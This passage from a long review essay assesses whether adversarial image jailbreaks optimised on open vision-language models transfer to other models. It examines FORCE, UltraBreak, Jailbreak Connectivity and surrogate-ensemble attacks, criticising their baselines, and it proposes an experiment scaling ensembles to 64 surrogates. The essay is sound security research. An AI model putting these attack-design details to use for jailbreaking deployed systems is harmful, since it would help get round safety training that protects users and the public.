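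## The view that the optimised images were overfitted to their surrogates

On the private-representation view, image jailbreaks fail to transfer because of how VLMs are designed. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues also suggested that the attack might be at fault. An image has so many adjustable values that the optimisation may exploit quirks of the surrogate, much as a statistical model with too many parameters fits noise in its data and predicts badly on new cases. If so, a better attack might transfer. Several groups claimed to have built one in 2025 and 2026, and the evidence for a method called UltraBreak is good enough to change the conclusion for open models.

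### How much freedom an image gives the attacker

The difference in size between the two search spaces is easy to calculate. With a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, the number of different 20-token suffixes is

160,000^20 ≈ 10^104

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, each of which can take 256 levels in an ordinary image file. The number of different images is

256^786,432 ≈ 10^1,900,000

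The first figure depends on the vocabulary (Llama 2's 32,000 tokens give about 10^90 suffixes), but no realistic vocabulary comes close to closing the gap.

These counts alone do not show that images will overfit. An input jailbreaks the surrogate if it makes a certain set of responses likely. Few 20-token strings can do this, so the search may have to find one that exploits something language models share. A vast number of images can do it, and most of them may work only because of the surrogate's exact weights. The loss does not favour the few that would also work on other models. The ensemble results fit this account, because Schaeffer and colleagues needed about as many steps to jailbreak eight models with one image as to jailbreak one.

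One objection is that images made to fool classifiers often transfer, even though the attacker has a similar amount of freedom. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has 150,528 values. If the attacker can move each value by at most 8 levels up or down, there are about 10^185,000 possible changes. Yet Liu and colleagues' images usually fooled a second classifier when any wrong label counted as a success.

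The objection defeats the simplest version of the conjecture, in which the number of adjustable values decides whether an attack transfers. It is weaker against the version in which transfer depends on the task. When Liu and colleagues optimised images on a single classifier to produce one particular wrong label, the images almost never transferred, even though they had as many adjustable values as images meant to cause any wrong label. Many images may cause some error in a way that works across classifiers, while the easiest ways to get one exact answer depend on the individual network. Jailbreaking a model is closer to getting one exact answer than to causing any error.

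Researchers can test this version of the conjecture by keeping the models the same and changing the attack. If overfitting is the problem, restricting the image should improve transfer, even if it makes the attack less effective on the surrogate.

### Fragile images

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, looked for signs of overfitting in the images themselves. They treated the loss as a landscape, where each possible image is a location and its loss is the height. A successful jailbreak sits at a low point. If that point lies in a broad valley, the image should still work after a small change to its pixels or to the model, whereas such a change can break an image in a narrow pit.

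The researchers optimised images on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5, limiting how far each pixel could change. They then perturbed the images or the model and checked whether the attack still worked.

| What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pixels, in the direction that raises the loss | A shift of 0.03 raised the loss from almost 0 to above 0.28, and the attack failed |
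| The model's weights | A change of 0.0002 was enough to make the attack fail |
| Vectors in the 11th layer, mixed with those of an ordinary image | The attack needed more than 90 percent of its own vectors |
| Vectors in the 31st layer, mixed in the same way | The attack still worked with 40 percent ordinary vectors |
| Bands of coarse or fine detail, removed one at a time | Late in the optimisation, removing one band of fine detail could make the attack fail |

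The last test separates an image into coarse patterns, which carry most of what a person recognises, and progressively finer detail. Partway through the optimisation, the attack depended mainly on coarse patterns, but it came to depend more on fine detail as the optimisation continued. The researchers also optimised images using only the coarser or only the finer half of the detail. After the same number of steps, the loss was 0.363 for the coarse half and 0.081 for the fine half. Fine detail therefore seems to make it easier to succeed on the surrogate, and the optimiser keeps adding it after the image already works.

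The results fit the overfitting view, but apart from the layer and detail tests, which the researchers repeated on InstructBLIP, the tests measure fragility only on the model they attacked. The pixel test also shows less fragility than it seems to. By Lin and colleagues' formula, a loss of 0.28 corresponds to a probability of about 76 percent for the target phrase, so the attack had only weakened when they counted it as a failure. Two separately trained VLMs also differ by far more than 0.0002 in their weights, so an image that survived these small disturbances might still fail on a different model.

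If the fragility limits transfer, removing it should make attacks transfer better. The researchers' correction, also called FORCE, pushes the optimisation towards images that still work after small changes and reduces the influence of fine detail. They compared it with the ordinary attack on 100 harmful requests, first with one image per request and then with up to 100, counting a success if any of them worked. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

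| Target model | Ordinary attack, one image | FORCE, one image | Ordinary attack, up to 100 images | FORCE, up to 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 26 | 26 | 61 | 69 |
| InstructBLIP | 53 | 55 | 84 | 92 |
| Idefics3 | 36 | 42 | 53 | 64 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

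With one image, the correction raised the success rate by 0 to 6 points. Each gain is small enough to be chance on 100 requests, although none of the eight changes was a decrease. With up to 100 images, the gains reached 11 points. Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 70 percent on the three commercial models, but that figure is relative, so a rise from 1 success to 2 counts as 100 percent.

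The high rates on the first three models are weak evidence of transfer, because the researchers did not report how often these models complied when given an ordinary image. The omission is more serious because they allowed 100 tries per request. A model with a 1 percent chance of complying on each try would comply at least once on about 63 percent of requests. The judging was fairly strict, since an answer had to contain no refusal phrase and be classified as harmful by the HarmBench classifier. However, in the researchers' published example for GPT-5, the answer is about a different subject from the request.

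A much older technique from attacks on classifiers did almost as well as FORCE, with success rates 0 to 4 points lower on the five open models. It randomly transforms the image during optimisation so that the result does not depend on exact pixel positions. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not a practical attack on commercial models. They give better evidence that ordinary jailbreak images are fragile than that making the images less fragile produces transfer.

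### UltraBreak

The strongest challenge to the 2024 result is *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its method, UltraBreak, constrains the image to favour patterns that still work when the picture changes slightly and to discourage fine pixel noise. It also optimises for surrogate responses close in meaning to the target, rather than for its exact wording.

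The researchers optimised one image on a single surrogate, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, and used it for every request and every open target. The targets were Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.6, Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V, which come from several developers. Alibaba's two Qwen targets belong to the same family as the surrogate, but the researchers say that they came from different training pipelines. The image jailbreaks of 2024 needed near-identical models to transfer, so this is a much harder test.

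The requests came from three public sets, including AdvBench and SafeBench. The researchers removed from SafeBench the requests they had used to optimise the image. They also removed requests for legal, financial and health advice, because answers to these are not clearly harmful, which left 315 requests. The AdvBench results are a further check, since the researchers had not used that set for the optimisation.

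UltraBreak also changes the text, putting each request into a fixed template that tells the model how to begin and format its answer. The template could raise the success rate on its own, so the most informative part of the paper is an ablation, in which the researchers removed one component at a time. The table shows average success rates, in percent, on four open models that they had not used to optimise the image.

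| What the target received | SafeBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Template only, no image | 40.8 | 25.5 |
| Template and an unrestricted image | 52.0 | 29.9 |
| Template and a restricted image that demands exact wording | 55.8 | 40.2 |
| Template and the full UltraBreak image | 71.8 | 57.6 |

The unrestricted image added 11 points on SafeBench and 4 on AdvBench. The full method added about 31 points to the template's rate on SafeBench and 32 on AdvBench. On a single model, chance is unlikely to produce a difference of more than about 8 points with SafeBench's 315 requests, or about 6 points with AdvBench's 520, so the full method's gain is too large to be noise.

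On SafeBench, the restriction had the effect that the overfitting view predicts. The unrestricted image worked on 89.8 percent of requests to the surrogate and the full method on only 81.6 percent, but the full method gained much more than that on other models. On AdvBench, however, the full method was also better on the surrogate, at 72.7 percent compared with 63.3 percent, so the unrestricted image may simply have been a weaker attack there.

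Neither change was enough alone. A restricted image that had to produce exact wording transferred better than an unrestricted one, but it was much less effective than the full method. Cui and colleagues argue that the restrictions make the loss landscape rough, which leaves the optimiser stuck in poor solutions, and that rewarding meaning smooths it again. In their plots of the loss around partly optimised images, the loss varied much more gently when they rewarded meaning. The plots cover only two random directions out of a very large number, so they illustrate the explanation but don't prove it.

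### Baseline rates and the text template

Results differ widely between the four models, so the next table lists them separately instead of averaging them. It also includes the success rate for the plain request, without the template or the attack. All figures are percentages.

| Target and request set | Plain request | Template only | Unrestricted image | Full UltraBreak image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
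| Qwen-VL-Chat, SafeBench | 22.9 | 51.1 | 49.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, SafeBench | 14.3 | 12.4 | 27.3 | 60.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6, SafeBench | 80.3 | 92.1 | 83.8 | 88.3 |
| GLM-4.1V, SafeBench | 46.0 | 7.6 | 47.6 | 66.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, AdvBench | 1.9 | 10.4 | 27.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, AdvBench | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 35.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6, AdvBench | 21.4 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.1V, AdvBench | 2.1 | 2.1 | 9.4 | 30.0 |

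LLaVA-1.6 provides no evidence of transfer, because the template alone jailbroke it on more than nine in ten requests. Adding the image barely raised the success rate on AdvBench and slightly lowered it on SafeBench. The final rates of 88 and 93 percent are the highest in the last column, so looking only at that column would make LLaVA-1.6 seem the most convincing case of transfer, although it is the least informative.

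The GLM-4.1V results exaggerate the gain on SafeBench. The template cut this model's compliance rate from 46.0 to 7.6 percent, and the full attack raised it to 66.0. That is a gain of 58 points over the template but only 20 over the plain request. The unrestricted image brought the rate back to 47.6, about the same as with no attack. Most of the unrestricted image's average gain on SafeBench comes from this one model, so the image may only have cancelled the template's effect.

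A stricter comparison uses the higher of the two baselines, plain request or template, for each model. The full method's average gain on SafeBench then falls from 31 points to 21, while its average gain on AdvBench stays at about 32. Both averages include LLaVA-1.6, which had hardly any room for improvement. On the other three models, the gains over the stricter baseline range from 20 to 62 points.

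On AdvBench, Qwen2.5-VL refused nearly every request when given the plain text, the template or the unrestricted image, but complied with more than a third when given the UltraBreak image. This is good evidence of transfer, because neither a high baseline nor the template can account for the difference.

One remaining weakness is that Cui and colleagues did not test the template with an ordinary photograph, which would show whether adding any picture changes how the models respond. Another is that they judged the answers with the HarmBench classifier, which Schaeffer and colleagues had rejected. As a second check, they scored the AdvBench answers with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. The average rose from 0.02 to 0.55 on Qwen-VL-Chat, to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and to 0.19 on GLM-4.1V. The image therefore did more than suppress refusals, though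 many of the answers from Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V must still have been of little use.

The ablation table also contains small errors. The template's four rates on AdvBench average 26.0, not the printed 25.5. In another variant's row, two of the AdvBench figures are identical to the SafeBench ones, and neither is a possible rate for 520 requests. These errors do not affect the comparison between the unrestricted image and the full method.

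### Why a restricted image might transfer

UltraBreak's restrictions worked by changing which solutions the optimiser could reach, not by making the search space as small as the one for text. A restricted image still has far more adjustable values than a text suffix. Cui and colleagues found that unrestricted images had no recognisable structure, but patterns resembling letters appeared when they required the image to survive small changes. They suggest that these patterns transfer because developers train many different VLMs to read text in pictures.

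If this is right, the overfitting view and the private-representation view partly describe the same thing. An unrestricted optimiser produces pixel noise, to which each model responds differently. Restrictions push it towards writing and familiar shapes, which separately trained models treat alike. The connector then matters less, because two connectors can produce quite different vectors for the letter A and both language models can still recognise it.

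The explanation is plausible but untested. Cui and colleagues did not check whether the target models read anything in the image. They could ask the models to describe it, or compare it with an ordinary picture of scattered letters.

### Commercial models

The case is much weaker for commercial systems. Cui and colleagues tested UltraBreak on three small commercial models and reported an average success rate of 32.3 percent, compared with 20.0 percent for the plain requests. The rate rose from 26.0 to 38.8 percent on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28.0 to 42.0 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6.0 to 16.0 percent on Claude 3 Haiku.

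They used a milder set of requests for this test, leaving out the most harmful ones partly so that the companies wouldn't block their accounts. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 2 percent, which suggests the set had about 50 requests. A gain of 12 points would then be about six extra answers per model. On a single model that could easily be luck, but three gains in the same direction are harder to dismiss as chance.

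The more serious problem is that the researchers reported no control with the template alone for the commercial models, in the main text or the appendices. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the template alone added 28 points on SafeBench, more than twice the average gain on the commercial models, so it could account for the whole improvement. An earlier method that optimises an image and a text suffix together also scored 37.8 percent on GPT-4.1 nano, nearly as high as UltraBreak.

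The effect disappeared on larger models. The success rate on GPT-5 was 24 percent without an attack and 26 percent with UltraBreak, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 30 to 20 percent. Cui and colleagues attribute this to size, since both models are much larger than the surrogate. In their tests within the Qwen family, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and declined with a larger target. But size is hard to separate from safety training, because the companies that build the largest models also tend to train them most carefully to refuse.

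### Jailbreak Connectivity

In October 2026, Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported much higher rates on newer models in *Jailbreak Connectivity*. They questioned the idea that each successful image sits in its own narrow, isolated region of low loss. They took two images that jailbroke Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and looked for a continuous path of low-loss images between them. Simply blending the two images failed at 9 of the 21 points sampled, but all 21 points worked along an optimised curved path.

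This does not contradict the fragility that Lin and colleagues found, because an image can be sensitive to changes in most directions but keep working when changed in a few others. A connected region on one model also need not exist on another. To improve transfer, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained small classifiers to predict whether each target model would answer and whether the answer would be harmful, and used them to steer the optimisation.

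The researchers optimised images for individual requests on Qwen3-VL and tested them on two other open models across 13 categories of request. GPT-6 judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives average success rates in percent. The plain-text baselines come from a separate experiment in which they attacked each model directly.

| Target model | Plain text | FORCE | Jailbreak Connectivity |
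|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 (8B) | 5.0 | 66.1 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 5.2 | 74.6 | 78.6 |

The method gained about 65 points over plain text on InternVL3.5 and about 73 on Gemma 3. However, the attack combines transfer with queries to the target, because Zhang and colleagues trained the classifiers on the target models' own responses to earlier jailbreak images. On InternVL3.5, removing the classifier that predicted refusals lowered the rate from 70.0 to 39.3 percent, and removing the one that predicted harmful answers lowered it to 54.9 percent. The researchers did not test a version with both classifiers removed, which would have measured transfer alone.

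Zhang and colleagues' figures for FORCE are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Lin and colleagues reached between 2 and 28 percent on Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL with up to 100 images per request, while Zhang and colleagues reached 66 and 75 percent with FORCE on two later models. Zhang and colleagues used a different surrogate, different requests and a different judge, and they do not discuss the gap. If one of these differences inflated FORCE's score, it may also have inflated that of their own method, which was only about 4 points better.

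Against the commercial models GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method succeeded on 41.9 and 47.1 percent of requests, compared with 17.3 and 19.7 percent for FigStep, which writes the request into the picture. Zhang and colleagues give no plain-text baseline for either model. Their baseline of about 5 percent for the open models is not a reliable guide, because their requests came from MM-SafetyBench, a public set on which Cui and colleagues measured an average success rate of 35.1 percent for five other open models without any attack. The set also includes the legal, financial and health questions that Cui's team had removed from SafeBench as ambiguous. On GPT-5.6, financial advice and legal opinion were among the three categories with the highest success rates, at 59.8 and 56.1 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for illegal activity.

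The researchers also made a universal image and tried it on 40 requests not used in the optimisation. It succeeded on 34 of them on Qwen3-VL and on 22 when they moved it to InternVL3.5. This is their closest result to the 2024 experiment. With a baseline near 5 percent, two successes would be normal and 22 would be a clear case of transfer. But the test covered a single target and a small set of requests, and the universal version of the method, as they define it, can use the same classifiers.

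### Attacking the image and the text together

In an earlier paper, *Align is not Enough*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) optimised a text suffix and an image at the same time, each with the other in place. They used LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2, both with 7 billion parameters, as surrogates and tested the attacks on more than a dozen other VLMs with 100 AdvBench requests. They counted successes in two ways, by the absence of refusal phrases and by asking GPT-4 whether the answer fulfilled the request. The two methods sometimes gave very different results. On InstructBLIP, every attack scored 99 or 100 percent by the first and between 26 and 66 percent by the second.

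Wang, Hu and colleagues optimised an image and a text suffix on LLaVA. GPT-4 judged this combined attack successful on 55 percent of requests to MiniGPT-v2 and 64 percent to MiniGPT-4. The image alone succeeded on 15 and 27 percent, and the suffix alone on 25 and 32 percent. The text was at least as useful as the image, and much of the success came from using both. Their tables do not include the rates without an attack, so it is unclear how much the combined attack gained. Averaging over slightly altered copies of the image, a step meant to prevent overfitting, added only 5 or 6 points.

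The results for mPLUG-Owl2 suggest that, without a baseline, attacks can appear to transfer when they don't. Niu and colleagues had reported their best transfer on this model. In the newer tests, images from the two surrogates scored 64 and 65 percent on their own, and suffixes scored 66 and 60 percent. Four different attacks are unlikely to work about equally well by coincidence. The simplest explanation is that mPLUG-Owl2 complies with about 60 percent of AdvBench requests anyway, in which case the 55 percent that Niu and colleagues achieved with a single image was not transfer either. On GPT-4o, none of the attacks exceeded 4 percent as judged by GPT-4, even when Wang, Hu and colleagues added examples of compliant answers to the conversation.

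### How far stronger optimisation has overturned the negative result

Ordinary attacks still fail to transfer, as Schaeffer and colleagues described. The earlier image-and-suffix method that Cui and colleagues used for comparison succeeded on 70.0 percent of AdvBench requests to its surrogate. On the five open models not used in the attack, it succeeded on an average of 5.2 percent, slightly below the 6.0 percent without any attack.

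The suggestion that VLMs may be inherently robust to transferred images has lost much of its support. UltraBreak used only one surrogate, and its image worked on models from other developers whose language models and connectors were not closely related to the surrogate's. Schaeffer and colleagues had acknowledged that a different optimisation method might have changed their findings. Overfitting therefore explains a substantial part of the 2024 failure to transfer, at least for open models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters.

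For the largest commercial models, the well-documented gains are close to zero, and the large reported gains lack a baseline. An inexpensive experiment could settle whether the image is responsible. A researcher could send the same requests to a commercial model as plain text, with the template alone, with the template and an ordinary photograph, and with the template and the optimised image, then have a judge rate how useful each answer would be for doing harm. Until someone publishes the results of all four conditions for one model, a success rate of 30 or 40 percent on a commercial system cannot be credited to the image.

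## The view that larger sets of surrogate models would succeed

If optimised images fail to transfer because they fit their surrogates too closely, an attacker can restrict the image, as Cui and colleagues did with a single surrogate, or use more surrogates. Statistical models overfit less when they learn from more data, and surrogates play the role of data in a transfer attack. Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer when they attacked three ensembles of eight VLMs, but results from image classifiers suggest that eight may have been too few.

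### More surrogates against image classifiers

An attacker cannot calculate a loss over models they have never seen, so they average it over the T surrogates they have:

(1/T) Σ L(fᵢ(image), label)

Here fᵢ is the i-th surrogate, and L is low when the surrogate gives the label the attacker wants. A pixel change lowers all T terms if it exploits something the surrogates share, but only one if it exploits a quirk of a single surrogate. With more surrogates, the optimiser should therefore rely more on shared features, which a model outside the set probably has too.

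*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches, and vision transformers, which relate all parts of the picture to one another. Its method gives more weight to a surrogate when the image changes computed from it also fool the other surrogates. Any wrong label counted as a success. The table shows average success rates, in percent, on three convolutional networks and three transformers outside the ensemble.

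| Surrogates | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| One convolutional, one transformer | 22.27 | 30.12 |
| Two convolutional, two transformers | 42.87 | 50.96 |
| Three convolutional | 56.79 | 13.58 |
| Three transformers | 36.53 | 72.74 |

Going from two surrogates to four raised both rates by about 21 points. But images made with three transformers fooled transformer targets much more often than images made with the mixed set of four, so the choice of surrogates mattered as well as their number. This was partly because some surrogates were closely related to the targets. The three transformers included Swin-T, a smaller version of the target Swin-S, and their images fooled Swin-S 97 percent of the time. The mixed set of four had no Swin model, and its images fooled Swin-S 61 percent of the time.

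VLMs show a similar pattern. In the 2024 study, ensembles of near-identical models produced strong transfer. *Mosaic* (2026) found that jailbreak images worked better when the surrogate came from the target's own family. A large ensemble may therefore succeed because it contains a relative of the target, rather than because of its size.

### The claimed scaling law

*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, first posted in November 2024) used far more surrogates. They collected 64 public image classifiers with many different designs and drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. They altered 100 photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 8 of its 255 levels, to try to make seven other classifiers give a particular wrong label (cat, car, ship, deer or bird). This is harder than causing any wrong label at all, and in 2016 images optimised on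 a single classifier had almost always failed to transfer in this way.

The success rate followed

success rate = α log T + C

where α depends on the target model, and C depends on things such as the label and the settings of the attack. Every doubling of the ensemble therefore adds the same number of points. Three doublings take an attacker from one surrogate to eight, and another three from eight to 64, so the law predicts as much improvement from the last 56 surrogates as from the first seven added to a single one. It can't hold indefinitely, because no success rate can exceed 100 percent.

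Liu and colleagues motivated the law with a theorem. It assumes that the surrogates are independent random draws from one population of models, and that the image optimised on them approaches the best possible image for that population as T grows. The difference between the two images' average losses then shrinks roughly as

D / (2T)

where D is the number of pixel values. The researchers acknowledge that their surrogates do not strictly meet the first assumption, because all are public models trained on the same collection of photographs. They treat the theorem as a sign of convergence, without deriving the measured law from it.

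The theorem is a poor guide at realistic sizes. With 150,528 pixel values and 64 surrogates, the formula gives a difference of about 1,200, while the measured losses usually lay between 0 and 10. The theorem also compares the optimised image with the best possible shared image, without showing that the latter works. If no single image can jailbreak most VLMs, adding surrogates only brings the optimised image closer to one that fails.

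### What counted as success on GPT-4o

The scaling-law paper's headline result is a success rate above 90 percent on GPT-4o. For this test, the researchers replaced the classifiers with 12 public vision encoders of the CLIP type. They altered each photograph to move the encoders' vectors for it towards their vectors for a picture of a chosen object, such as a cat. They then asked GPT-4o and eight other VLMs to describe the altered photographs, and counted an attack as successful if a GPT model judged that the description mentioned the object.

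The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Target model and largest pixel change | Cat | Car | Ship | Deer | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8 levels | 58 | 22 | 57 | 40 | 56 |
| GPT-4o, 16 levels | 99 | 52 | 91 | 89 | 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16 levels | 91 | 42 | 79 | 74 | 80 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16 levels | 92 | 50 | 82 | 82 | 83 |

The rate exceeded 90 percent for three of the five objects, and only with the larger pixel change. The average for GPT-4o was 86 percent. Liu and colleagues also used a stricter rule that counted an attack as a failure if the description mentioned noise, poor quality or signs of alteration. Under that rule, they report success rates above 30 percent for most objects with changes of up to 8 levels.

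These are still impressive results for models whose internals the researchers could not see. But the researchers did not send any harmful requests, so the 90 percent figure measures how often GPT-4o named the wrong thing in a picture, not how often it was jailbroken. A reader who sees only "attack success rate" next to "GPT-4o" could easily mistake it for a jailbreak rate.

The researchers also tried the images they had optimised on the 64 classifiers on three open VLMs, including LLaVA 1.5 and DeepSeek-VL. These models were harder to fool than classifiers, but the success rate again rose with the size of the ensemble. Altered images can therefore transfer to these kinds of VLM when the aim is to change what the model reports seeing. Schaeffer and colleagues, however, found no jailbreaks that transferred to the copy of LLaVA 1.5 or the DeepSeek-VL model among their 30 VLMs.

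### Misdescribing a picture and answering a harmful request

An attack on Google's chatbot Bard shows how different the two aims are. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) altered each of 100 photographs to push its vectors in three vision encoders as far as possible from their original values. They did not target any particular wrong answer. They then recorded three kinds of failure in Bard's replies.

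| Largest pixel change | Wrong description | "Blindness" to the picture | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 levels | 12 | 27 | 4 |
| 32 levels | 28 | 38 | 4 |

Because there were 100 photographs, these counts are also percentages. They add up to a success rate of 43 percent for the smaller change and 70 percent for the larger one, but most of those successes were replies in which Bard did not use the picture. A refusal also counted as a success, whereas an attacker in a jailbreak experiment is trying to prevent refusals.

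Misdescription may transfer more easily than a jailbreak because VLMs learn to recognise many of the same things. Developers train them on a huge number of pictures of cats, and every successful VLM learns to label those pictures "cat", so an attacker who moves a photograph towards "cat" in a dozen encoders is aiming at something nearly all VLMs have learned.

The altered images support this. Liu and colleagues found that the changes looked more like the chosen object as the ensemble grew. When they allowed changes of up to 64 levels, they could see fur in the images aimed at "cat" and antlers in those aimed at "deer". A large ensemble seems to succeed by adding recognizable features of the object to the image.

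No ordinary picture means "comply with the next request", so it is less clear what an image optimised against a large ensemble of VLMs would look like. It might contain writing, which would fit both the letter-like shapes in Cui and colleagues' images and the success of FigStep. The models therefore probably share some weakness, but nobody has shown that adding surrogates would help an unrestricted optimiser find it.

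Changing a VLM's answer is also much easier than controlling it. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tried to make four open VLMs include a chosen phrase, such as a web address, in their answers to harmless questions. They optimised one image on several VLMs, then used a separate network to turn it into faint noise on an ordinary photograph. The noise noticeably changed the answer in 66.4 percent of 6,615 tests. The answer contained something related to the chosen phrase in 0.756 percent of tests, and the phrase itself, nearly word for word, in two. Counting every changed answer as a success would make the attack's success rate about 90 times higher than counting only answers related to the phrase.

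Some control over commercial models is possible, however. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) set out to help teachers detect students who copy answers from AI assistants. They optimised faint changes to the pictures in multiple-choice questions against an ensemble of open models, so that an assistant would choose a particular wrong letter. They tested the questions on Claude Opus 4.8, two Gemini 3 models and three models from the GPT-5 family.

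Transfer was limited, but it was enough to build a 20-question assignment. The researchers started with 300 questions and queried the assistants repeatedly to find the ones that produced the intended letter often enough. Their results show that some images transfer to current commercial models, but not that a typical image does. Each image also had to work for only one question, and safety training does not discourage a model from choosing the wrong letter, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work across many requests that the model has learned to refuse.

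### Does failure with eight predict failure with more?

Jailbreaking eight VLMs together took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, so Schaeffer and colleagues inferred that ensembles alone are "unlikely to provide sufficiently many constraints" on the image.

The earlier simplified example, in which a model complies when a weighted sum of the pixel values is high enough, helps to test this inference. Let every model's list of weights have length 1, and let ρ be the similarity between any two lists, from 0 for models with nothing in common to 1 for identical models. The most efficient image against T surrogates follows the sum of their lists. Each surrogate's total then gets a contribution of 1 from its own list and ρ from each of the other T − 1, while a model outside the ensemble gets ρ from each of the T lists. The share of the attack's effect that carries over to the outside model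 is

share = ρT / (1 + ρ(T − 1))

| Surrogates (T) | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 7% | 47% |
| 64 | 6% | 39% | 88% |
| 256 | 20% | 72% | 97% |

In the middle column, the effect would be too small to notice with eight surrogates but substantial with 64. The negative result with eight counts against the right-hand column, but it can't distinguish between the other two. If ρ were exactly zero, no number of surrogates would help.

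The number of optimisation steps also does not show whether a larger ensemble would succeed. With ρ = 0.01, a pixel change of a given size has about 37 percent as much effect on each of eight surrogates as it would have on a single surrogate. The attacker can make up for this by changing the pixels about 2.7 times as much, which is easy when nothing limits the changes. Eight VLMs could therefore be as easy to jailbreak as one even if they share a weakness that a much larger ensemble would expose. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that each model constrains the image very little, but the constraints from many models can add up.

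The scaling law for classifiers gives a more pessimistic forecast. If the three doublings from one surrogate to eight raised the success rate by less than the roughly 10 points of random variation, three more would add less than another 10, for a total gain below 20 points at 64 surrogates. The two forecasts differ because the law assumes a steady rise with each doubling, while the simplified example allows a slow start and a faster rise later. Neither describes real VLMs well enough to replace an experiment.

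The choice of optimiser might matter more as ensembles grow. Liu and colleagues found that as they added classifiers, up to 30, the gradients increasingly cancelled out and their simple average fell almost to zero. To avoid this, they used a method from the Bard paper. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had argued that an image transfers best if its loss stays low after small changes and it lies close to the best image for each surrogate, so their method favours changes on which the surrogates' gradients agree.

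The 2024 study's standard optimiser had no visible difficulty with eight VLMs, but it might with 64. If it did, a failure would be better evidence about the optimiser than about whether the models share a weakness.

### What a decisive experiment would look like

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published study that attacks dozens of VLMs with one jailbreak image, partly because of the computation required. Zhang and colleagues considered optimising against all their target models at once but decided that this takes too much computation as the number of models grows, because every step requires running each large model.

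Liu and Lao's comparison of two, three and four VLMs is the closest thing to a test of ensemble size. The share of changed answers rose from 50.0 to 66.2 to 74.7 percent, but one model's shrinking share of the tests may explain almost all of the rise. That model, BLIP-2, never changed its answers, while the other three changed nearly all of theirs. Judging by the number of tests, the researchers seem to have scored each ensemble on the models it contained and included BLIP-2 in all three, so its share of the tests would have fallen from a half to a third to a quarter. The rate at which the chosen content appeared showed no trend, going from 0.68 to 0.86 to 0.71 percent. The comparison was also about inserting phrases, and it did not measure transfer to models outside the ensemble.

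A decisive experiment would increase the number of surrogates from 8 to 16, 32, 64 and preferably more, with several random selections at each size. Liu and colleagues found that results from small ensembles vary a great deal with the models chosen, so a single selection could mislead. The surrogates should differ in their vision encoders and language models, and each should have a separately trained connector.

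The researchers would score the images on a family of VLMs that they had left out of the surrogate set. No surrogate should share the targets' language model, encoder or developer, because the classifier results show how much one close relative can raise the success rate. Testing a few relatives of the surrogates as well would help confirm that the images can transfer at all. The scoring would need the same safeguards as any other test of transfer, including a measured baseline.

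Two further comparisons would make the result easier to interpret:

- **Another aim.** The researchers could use the same ensembles to make images that cause misdescription. If misdescription spread to the left-out family as the ensembles grew and jailbreaks did not, the difference would come from the aim of the attack, since the models and the number of surrogates would be the same.
- **A restricted image.** They could run every ensemble once with unrestricted images and once with restrictions like those of Cui and colleagues. Restrictions leave the optimiser fewer ways to satisfy each model separately, so additional surrogates might help a restricted image more.

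The experiment is expensive but within reach of a well-funded group. Sixty-four models with 7 billion parameters each would need about 900 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, plus memory for gradients. With the Prismatic code, training them would take at most about 24 days on one machine with eight Nvidia A100 chips. Optimising the attack might take no more computation than researchers have already used. Each attack on eight models in 2024 ran for the equivalent of 400,000 steps on a single model, far more than it needed. Attacking 64 models for 5,000 steps would take the equivalent of 320,000.

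If jailbreak success on the left-out family clearly rose as surrogates were added, that would show that the 2024 ensembles were too small. If success stayed flat up to 64 surrogates, that would be strong evidence against the view that larger sets would succeed, particularly if misdescription rose over the same range. A very weak shared vulnerability could still exist, since with ρ = 0.001 even 64 surrogates carry over only 6 percent of the effect. An attacker would then need hundreds or thousands of sufficiently different VLMs, and it is doubtful that so many exist.

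## What the negative results rule out and how other researchers have read them

Nobody has yet attacked dozens of varied VLMs with one image, so the study by Schaeffer and colleagues remains the main evidence that ordinary image jailbreaks do not transfer. Its results support a conclusion only about one method of attack on one kind of open model, though other researchers have sometimes drawn wider conclusions from them. Inferring that closed commercial systems are safe from images optimised on open models requires several assumptions that the study did not test.

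### What the study covered

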